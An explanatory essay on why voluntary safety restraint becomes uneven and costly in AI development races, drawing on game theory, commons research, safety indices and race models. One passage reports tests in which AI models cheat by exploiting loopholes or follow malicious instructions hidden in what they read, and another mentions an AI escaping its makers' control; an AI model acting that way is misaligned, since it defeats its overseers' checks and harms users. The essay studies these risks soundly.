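# Why voluntary ethical restraint becomes uneven and costly in a technology race

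## What does the argument claim?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, promised to pause development if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards for them. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with narrower, conditional ones. The research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's main justification was a collective action problem, because catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others.

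That reasoning is one case of a general argument about ethical restraint in technology races. Ethical restraint means holding back from something useful or profitable because it may harm others. For example, a company might delay a product until testers have finished, or turn down a customer. A technology race is a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever develops the technology first, so each competitor's speed puts pressure on the rest. When restraint is a voluntary commitment, no outside body can force anyone to keep it.

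Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early full statement of the argument as it applies to AI companies, while all three worked at OpenAI. The argument has since become close to the industry's own view. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that train models at or near the most capable level of the day) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

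### The steps

1. Holding back costs the actor who does it time, revenue or both.
2. The safety that it buys goes to everyone, rivals included.
3. Nothing obliges the rivals to hold back too.
4. Rewards go to whoever is ahead, so the restrained actor loses ground.
5. Restraint then shrinks, because the actor abandons it to keep up, or else it survives only among actors who no longer set the pace.

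Askell and colleagues say that a company that holds back spends money on testing and on research into a system's social effects, gives up products it declines to build (such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties), and loses a head start. It is unclear how much a head start is worth. A company that arrives first can patent its work, lock in users and hire scarce researchers before anyone else does. A company that arrives later can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulators to settle the rules, and some of the business literature finds that this is often the better position. If being first is worth little, a company loses little by holding back. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that arriving later can be better, and present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

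A company keeps some of the benefit of its own restraint, because customers pay more for products they trust, and courts and regulators punish dangerous ones. But buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex AI model is, and many of the harms would fall on people who never bought anything. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that each company gains when its competitors improve their security but is tempted not to pay for its own.

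A few laws now partly bind the rivals. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced its new policy. This is a much weaker requirement than having to slow down.

The argument's final step is the most pessimistic and has the least evidence so far. Anthropic warns in the July 2026 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moves, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed its policy based on a forecast.

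### Uneven, costly, futile

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Remarks like this conflate three claims, any one of which can be true while the other two are false: that restraint will be uneven, that it will be costly to those who practise it, and that it will fail to reduce the total risk.

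In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what users ask and what the models answer. Only some other companies have installed similar filters, so the restraint is uneven. But Anthropic reports that it managed this alone, with a reasonable burden on its operations, and the safeguards presumably made its own models harder to misuse.

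Drug companies, by contrast, all have to do expensive safety testing, because regulators keep untested drugs off the market, and patients are safer for it. "Costly" can mean either that a precaution takes money and time or that it makes a company lose ground to competitors. Drug trials are costly only in the first sense, because competitors have to run them too. AI developers worry about the second, which arises only when a competitor doesn't exercise the same restraint.

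Restraint could also be useless even if every developer adopted it equally and at little cost. For example, they might all install the same inexpensive filter, and determined users might get around it.

The other two claims only weakly support the conclusion people tend to draw from them, that restraint is futile. Even if the leading company slows down at great expense and nobody joins it, total risk may still fall if the followers depend on the leader for ideas. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that they largely do. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. A leader that held back such a release would have kept that evidence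 from its competitors. This effect is much smaller for a company in the middle of the pack, because customers and researchers can go elsewhere.

Anthropic states in its policy that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than that the pause would be futile. This assumes that the company that stops would have used its position better than the companies that replace it. The assumption may be true, but every competitor is inclined to believe it about itself.

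### The games behind the argument

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. For example, housemates may all want a clean kitchen, but each would prefer that someone else wash up. Outsiders sometimes benefit when cooperation fails. A price war is a collective action problem for shops but helps their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving problems of that kind. More often, as with pollution, the public is harmed.

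Askell and colleagues loosened an older definition, which required not cooperating to be the better choice for each party *whatever* the others do. Their definition requires only that it be the better choice given what each party expects the others to do, so it covers two quite different games.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where they both cooperate to the one where neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to an experiment in early 1950, in which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. Two shops on the same street can face the same dilemma when deciding whether to open on Sundays. A shop that opens wins the other's customers if the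 other stays closed, and avoids losing its own if the other opens. So both open, sell about as much in seven days as they used to sell in six, and lose their day off.

A stag hunt is a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and worst if the other does not. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's, which the glossary entry *Assurance Game* retells, in which two hunters can take a stag together or each settle for a rabbit alone. Two friends who have agreed to carry a wardrobe upstairs on Saturday morning face the same choice. If both turn up, neither regrets coming, but if only one does, that friend has wasted the morning. Neither wants to stay at home while the other waits, so the only thing that could keep either away is doubt that the other will come.

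The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in what a player would do if *certain* that the other would cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shopkeeper would open anyway, while in the stag hunt, the friend would come and carry the wardrobe. Much of the public discussion overlooks this difference. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a news report of July 2026, applies the label because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, while a company that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether a company would still race if it knew that the others had stopped, which is much harder to find out.

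An arms race is an escalation in which each side builds up because the other does. Something similar happens in a noisy restaurant when each table talks louder to be heard over the others, until everyone is shouting and nobody hears any better. Scholars of war use the term more narrowly. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre uses Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more roughly comparable rivals to increase their military spending by more than 10 per cent a year, when 4 to 5 per cent is normal. Scharre's classic examples are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race of the Cold War. He found that military AI did not qualify. An outside estimate put American defence spending on it at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is now old, and it excludes private investment, which was already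 much larger.

In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their standards in turn so as not to fall behind. Suppose one bicycle courier starts riding through red lights. He delivers faster and gets more work, so the others do the same, and they end up ranked as before but with more accidents. Askell and colleagues describe the same sequence for AI. One company cuts its safety spending, which improves its expected position in the race and worsens the others'. The others then cut their own safety spending to recover. This can continue until winning is barely worthwhile even for the winner.

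### Companies and states

Journalists and politicians use "AI race" for both the contest between companies and the one between the United States and China, but the prizes differ. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that companies compete for revenue and market share. Several companies can profit in the same market. States compete for security, where one side's gain is often the other's loss. Scharre prefers to call military competition in AI a security dilemma, a situation in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. At the extreme, advocates of a national project to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, expect the prize to be a decisive military advantage over everyone else.

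Enforcement also differs between financial markets and states. After automated trading caused sudden market crashes, regulators imposed automatic halts on all traders at once. States have no regulator above them, so any agreement has to come from the states themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but can hardly do so beyond the borders of a sovereign state.

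A government that could force all its companies to hold back has a reason not to when it believes it is in a race with other states. Arbel and Tokson document this in the United States, where the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race" and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

Coming second in a market is usually survivable and sometimes preferable. Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects in AI that let a first mover keep its customers, and AI companies trade places on the leaderboards from month to month. They think states can survive second place too, because ideas leak and leads are short. They admit exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades because rivals cannot easily copy the manufacturing skill involved. A more serious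 exception would be AI that speeds up its own development, so that a lead grows instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. *Pacing the Frontier* gives more cause for concern, stating that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is still a mistake. An AI able to overpower any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the AI was finished. And the few people in charge of it could overturn their own country's institutions. A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer joint restraint to racing,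 even against a rival that held back. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race between states as a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", in which the obstacle to restraint is fear of the other side. The argument is strong for a state that believes in the dangers, but a government confident that it can control what it builds has different preferences, so the stag hunt does not describe its situation.

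### Four answers

Most people who accept the argument as it stands conclude that binding rules are needed. Grey and Segerie point to the drug industry, where companies compete fiercely but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulation, liability and wary buyers have raised the minimum standard a company must meet to compete. But rules can also be uneven. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant quotes an earlier warning that even regulation might be too hard to enforce on everyone, so that the responsible actors are the ones who comply. Companies can also move to a country with laxer laws.

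A more hopeful answer is that companies follow each other's good example. Anthropic had this in mind in 2023 when it described a race to the top, in which competitors raise their standards in turn. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a similar case from September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, unilaterally committed the company to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Both steps require companies to give up far less than a pause would, so the evidence to look for is whether rivals also copy restraint that hurts them.

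Others deny that the race is a fact everyone must simply adapt to. Arbel and Tokson call it a self-fulfilling belief, because each side takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent, and they add that it gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the idea to the belief that whichever country first built human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Changing what the two sides believe about each other could end the race if it is a stag hunt, where each does best to cooperate if it expects the other to, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. In either game, a single actor who stops believing in the race still faces competitors who continue it.

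The last answer is that, even if the predictions are right, taking part in something dangerous does not become permissible just because restraint is costly or others will not share it. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left Anthropic in September 2026, before his stock options vested, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Someone who resigns for that reason can accept that the work will continue without them.

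## Why does restraint that rests on conscience end up uneven?

When a researcher such as Coxon leaves an AI company on principle, the colleagues who stay have, on average, fewer objections. This selection effect makes the company slightly less cautious, even though nobody's conscience has weakened. Restraint can also become uneven in three other ways, even if nobody leaves. Well-meaning people judge the same risk differently, competition makes it harder to act on scruples, and loosely worded promises let each company decide what it has promised.

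### Selection against conscience

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything he earns by selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. His gain exceeds his share of the loss, so he adds the animal. The others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

Hardin thought that appealing to the herdsmen's consciences would backfire in the long run. Some people respond to such appeals more than others, and whatever grass they leave goes to those who respond less. Hardin was writing about population growth, and he borrowed the argument from Charles Galton Darwin. If people have fewer children out of conscience, those with less conscience will raise a larger share of the next generation. Hardin added that conscience need not be genetic for this to happen,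 since children also learn attitudes from their parents. He also held that the argument applies wherever society asks someone who is exploiting a commons to hold back.

Selection can favour careless companies if they grow faster than careful ones. Suppose careful companies produce half of an industry's output and grow by 50 per cent a year, while careless ones produce the other half and double every year. After five years the careful companies produce only about 19 per cent of the total, although none of them has lowered its standards or broken a promise. This example assumes that care slows growth. If customers and researchers preferred careful companies strongly enough, selection would favour those companies instead.

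Hardin also thought that appeals to conscience put people in a "double bind". The herdsman hears that others will condemn him if he doesn't hold back. He also senses that they will privately think him a simpleton if he does, because they will go on grazing. The bind is easy to recognise, although the theory Hardin cited, that double binds help to cause schizophrenia, is dated. A developer that paused alone might win praise from safety advocates while its investors asked why it was giving away its lead.

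Hardin's alternative was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". People grumble about taxes but accept compulsory ones, because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. He wanted to apply the same principle to childbearing and end people's freedom to decide the size of their families. Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world, mostly without compulsion, because many parents wanted fewer children for their own reasons. Hardin had misjudged what was in their interest. Someone who applies his argument to AI companies could make the same mistake if safety serves the companies' interests better than it seems to.

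### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources, beginning with a group in southern California that shared a water table. She found that users can often look after such a resource for generations without rules imposed from above. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, explained this by dropping the assumption that everyone is a "rational egoist" interested only in their own gain. Experiments and field studies pointed to two other types of people. Conditional cooperators do their share as long as enough others do theirs. Willing punishers penalise people who don't do their share, even at a loss to themselves.

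Conditional cooperators differ in how much free riding they will tolerate. The least tolerant cut back first, which discourages the next least tolerant, and so on. If they cannot talk to each other or penalise anyone, only the most determined still contribute at the end. Restraint therefore becomes uneven because people give up at different times, even if those who show restraint lose no ground.

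Penalties can stop this decline. Ostrom cites experiments in the United States, Switzerland and Japan in which the people who trusted others least at the start were more willing than the rest to pay for a sanctions system. Once they had one, they tended to become strong cooperators. In every self-organised arrangement known to have lasted for generations, the users spent resources on watching and penalising each other.

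Ostrom eventually identified eight conditions that make success more likely, which an essay on David Sloan Wilson's website, also called *The Tragedy of the Commons*, lists. Three of them matter most for a technology race:

- **Clear membership.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and who has to follow the rules.
- **Monitoring.** Someone checks what the users actually do.
- **Graduated sanctions.** A first offence brings a mild penalty and repeated offences bring harsher ones, so a single lapse need not end the cooperation.

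Ostrom and Hardin disagreed less than people usually think. Hardin accepted that people can restrain themselves by agreeing to coerce one another, and Ostrom showed that they can often do this without a government. Neither expected conscience to last long without support.

AI developers meet these conditions poorly. A new company can join the race without anyone's permission. A developer cannot see what a rival is training in its data centres the way a fisherman can see his neighbour's boat come in. GovAI notes that even the risk reports Anthropic introduced in 2026 rely largely on self-reporting. The companies have also agreed on no penalty for a competitor that breaks its word.

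### Differences in judgement

Restraint can fail even if every developer cares only about the common good, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, because the actor most optimistic about the step can then decide for all of them. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, so it releases the particles and the planet cools.

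The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful step to be safe, and *N* the number of actors. Each actor judges correctly with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them judge correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose five well-meaning developers are deciding whether to release similar models, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers, it is about 65 per cent.

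The curse is worst when the harm is moderate, because few people misjudge an obvious disaster. The curse also depends on developers making independent errors, which is doubtful in AI because developers run similar tests, read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were, but any harmful release would come from all of them at once.

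After one developer releases a model, the effect of the other four developers' restraint depends on how the model is released. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and the others' restraint cannot undo that. But when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the harm depends more on how many people use it, and the others' restraint still helps somewhat.

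Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Where that isn't possible or doesn't produce agreement, each can set a higher bar for acting by asking whether the step would still look worthwhile if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the benefit to be above zero. With two actors the bar rises to 0.54, and with four to 1, which is as large as the typical error in their estimates. These figures assume that everyone follows the same rule. If only the more thoughtful developers follow it, they become still more cautious while the rest carry on as before, which makes restraint more uneven.

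The same formula applies when an action requires everyone to take part, so that any one of them can block it. Suppose five developers would pause only if all of them did, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the pause unnecessary. The pause then fails 41 per cent of the time, even if none of them is selfish.

It is less clear that people should defer to the group in practice. A critical post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. One of their cases, that of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, is hard to judge. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues,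 which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. People in a race, then, can also misjudge how far their rivals have got.

### Market pressure

The economist Andrei Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that business owners value ethical conduct. He treats it as a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises, like holidays. Suppose one shoe manufacturer starts to employ children because they are cheaper than adults. It lowers its prices, its competitors have to match them, and their profits fall. The other owners may dislike child labour as much as before, but they can no longer afford to pay as much to avoid it. Some start to employ children too, and prices fall further.

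On this account, owners with profits to spare keep up their restraint longest. Shleifer expects protests to work on Nike, which earns extra profit from its name, but not on a subcontractor that barely covers its costs. Restraint would then be uneven even among equally scrupulous owners, because some can afford it more easily.

Shleifer's discussion of corruption makes the mechanism more precise. An importer who bribes an official to charge a lower tariff saves money and can undercut honest importers, so they come under pressure to bribe as well. A bribe for a permit that the importer was entitled to anyway *raises* costs, so the importer has a reason to report it. Competition between firms spreads misconduct that saves money, and some misconduct doesn't. (Officials may also have to buy their posts, which spreads both kinds.)

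His other examples are high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. The earnings example is probably the closest to AI. During the technology bubble, some young companies issued shares to pay their running costs, so a company that inflated its earnings could raise money more cheaply than an honest rival. AI developers also need investors, who may prefer the company that releases models fastest.

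Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it drives innovation and makes societies richer. Richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both in what they buy and through the laws they enforce. He adds that their moral views tend to become less tribal and more concerned with cooperation. But such growth takes decades. Shleifer himself rejects the hope that customers will eventually reward the ethical firm, because it may go out of business first, and a short technology race would leave even less time. He also argues from examples and does not measure how often competition has these effects.

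Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their theoretical model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, except that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. If they are right, competition mainly weakens restraint at the few companies that were holding back the most.

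Many AI experts consider the problem serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems tied for the most severe, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical countermeasures, the figure fell below 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions that nobody can check against past frequencies, but they suggest the experts think the pressure can be reduced.

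### Vague terms

A promise can also be so vague that two companies keep it in quite different ways. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once models could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, every frontier developer should make "a strong argument" that its users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not specify which tests would settle the question, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to know. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility, which is that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

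Two companies could adopt this recommendation word for word, and one might spend months on trials with outside biologists while the other asks its own staff for a ten-page memo. Both could sincerely say they had made a strong argument. In the unilateralist's curse, developers give different answers to the same question, but here they disagree about what the question is. A company in a hurry will also tend to find the looser reading reasonable, so the heaviest burden falls on the company that takes the promise most seriously.

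More exact wording would help, but a company that fixes a numerical threshold too early may find that it measured the wrong thing, and must then follow a bad rule or break its commitment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to remove judgement altogether. A developer reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes that AI has doubled the pace of progress or expects that it will. Two developers with the same data could easily expect different things. Anthropic thinks that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether each developer's arguments are good enough.

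### How uneven is it now?

The most detailed recent comparison is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, on the American scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score.

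| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

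The top score is eight times the bottom one. Nationality explains little of the gap, since the three companies with a failing overall grade are American, Chinese and European. Four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) have not published a safety framework.

The gap is much narrower in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans, because no company does well. The leaders have also moved closer to the rest on pausing unilaterally, the form of restraint that would set a company back most. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to do so. The companies therefore differ a great deal in how much they test and disclose, but much less in whether they would pause alone.

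The index measures what outsiders can see. The institute cannot verify what companies report, and it says it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Four of the five lowest-scoring companies did not answer its survey, and answering was one of the indicators. The experts could also weight the indicators within each area as they liked, so another panel might have produced different scores. The grades also don't show why a company scored badly. It may care less about safety, have less money to spend on it, or sincerely think the danger is small.

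Other comparisons also show wide gaps, but they rank the companies differently. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores only what companies disclose about their models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the index's 2025 edition gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and xAI 14, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the middle.

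iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the security company Gray Swan's tests of the models themselves. In tests of whether models cheat by exploiting loopholes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 per cent of the time. But when testers hid malicious instructions in material the models were reading, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted best.

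## When do the incentives punish the one who holds back?

Whether a developer loses its place in a race by holding back depends mainly on how much faster it could go by cutting corners and how much danger that would create for everyone, itself included. A small game with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

### One game, three outcomes

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A disaster leaves both with nothing, so a developer's expected payoff is 100 times the chance that no disaster happens, times its chance of winning.

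In case A, a fast developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if one is fast and 35 per cent if both are. So a fast developer with a careful rival expects 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64, and the careful rival expects 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16.

Case B has the same speed advantage as case A but raises the risk to 50 per cent if one developer is fast and 60 per cent if both are. Case C has the same risks as case A, but a fast developer beats a careful one only 55 per cent of the time.

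| | Both careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 47.5 | 64 | 16 | 32.5 |
| Case B | 47.5 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Case C | 47.5 | 44 | 36 | 32.5 |

Case A is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by going fast whether its rival is careful (64 against 47.5) or fast (32.5 against 16), so both go fast and end up with less than if both had been careful.

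Case B is a stag hunt. Going fast is still the better reply to a fast rival, but against a careful rival it now yields 40 instead of 47.5. Being careful is the better choice only if a developer is at least 57 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too.

In case C, being careful is best whatever the rival does. A careful developer facing a fast rival gets 36 to the rival's 44 and might feel that the race is punishing it, but it would get only 32.5 if it sped up too.

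Restraint therefore loses ground in all three cases, but the conclusion that a self-interested developer should give it up follows fully only in case A. With the risks of case A, a developer gains from going fast only if doing so wins more than about 59 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, a developer facing a careful rival no longer gains from going fast once a single fast developer creates a risk above about 41 per cent.

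A little algebra shows when trust can matter at all. Let *q* be the chance that a fast developer beats a careful one, and let *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the risk of disaster with no, one and two fast developers. A stag hunt needs two things to be true:

- care is the better reply to care: *q*(1 − *r*₁) < ½(1 − *r*₀)
- speed is the better reply to speed: (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*₁) < ½(1 − *r*₂)

Adding the two gives *r*₁ > ½(*r*₀ + *r*₂), so the first fast developer must add more danger than the second. That is plausible if one uncontrolled system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but less plausible for ordinary accidents, which add up across companies.

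Developers may also disagree about which case they are in. Suppose one believes the numbers in case A and the other believes those in case B. The first goes fast whatever the other does. The second knows this and expects 10 from care and 20 from speed. It therefore goes fast too, even though it believes that the two of them are running a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

### Choosing once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of such a race, in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

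A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The price is an extra risk ε in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The teams stop trimming when gain and loss are equal:

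*s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five. The zero corresponds to case C, where capability counts for enough, or losing hurts little enough, that no team gains by cutting its precautions at all.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that, in their model, teams are always safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With two teams, full enmity and capability counting for twice as much (*µ* = 2), the risk is then zero. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's, it rises to 42 per cent, because the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close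 behind. When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, however, full information can be safer than letting each team know only about itself.

More teams usually mean more danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. If capability also matters a great deal, five teams can be slightly safer than two.

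Each team in this model chooses once and can't react to what the others do. The teams also know exactly how dangerous they are being, which real developers don't.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, apply a similar game to two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most work. The first country to build it gets *A*, the second gets a smaller amount *B*, and if either has rushed, both pay a cost *c*. A careful country facing a rushing one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

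(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt if the cost is larger than that. If first place is worth 100, second place 20, and *x* is 20 per cent, rushing pays against a careful rival as long as the shared cost is below 24.

The inequality contains *A* − *B*, so a country's temptation to rush depends on the gap between first and second place. A huge prize creates little temptation if the runner-up gets most of it. Case C can't occur in this game, but only because the cost is assumed to be the same whether one country rushes or both do, so a country whose rival is already rushing adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues say the game changes if two rushing countries are more dangerous than one.

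### Choosing again every round

A real race lasts for years, and developers can watch each other and change course. The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modeled such a race in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, developers choose between unsafe work and safe work, which is slower and costs more. They also earn something each round from the products they have so far. The follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), explains that they divide that market in proportion to their speed.

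*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical version. The market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. Two safe developers split the market and each earn 1 after paying for safety. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each. If only one is safe, it earns 0.6 and the other earns 2.4. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. But a winner that worked unsafely may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, up to a fixed maximum.

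Working this out for developers that never change their behaviour gives the following average totals:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, a developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers also do slightly better than two safe ones, so they face no dilemma from their own point of view. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only from about 13 to 51 per cent. At 60 and 90 per cent, it is a stag hunt.

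In an evolutionary model, players tend to copy strategies that have earned more rather than calculate the best move, and occasionally one switches at random. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compares four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening safely and the other unsafely. When copying follows earnings closely, "always unsafe" spreads most at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the copier that opens unsafely at 60 per cent, and the copier that opens safely at 90 per cent. "Always safe" doesn't spread most at any of these levels, even where safety earns the most.

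In this game, only the developer that cut corners suffers the setback. The model is therefore of little use for understanding disasters that also hit careful rivals or the public, who would have more reason to want restraint than the table shows.

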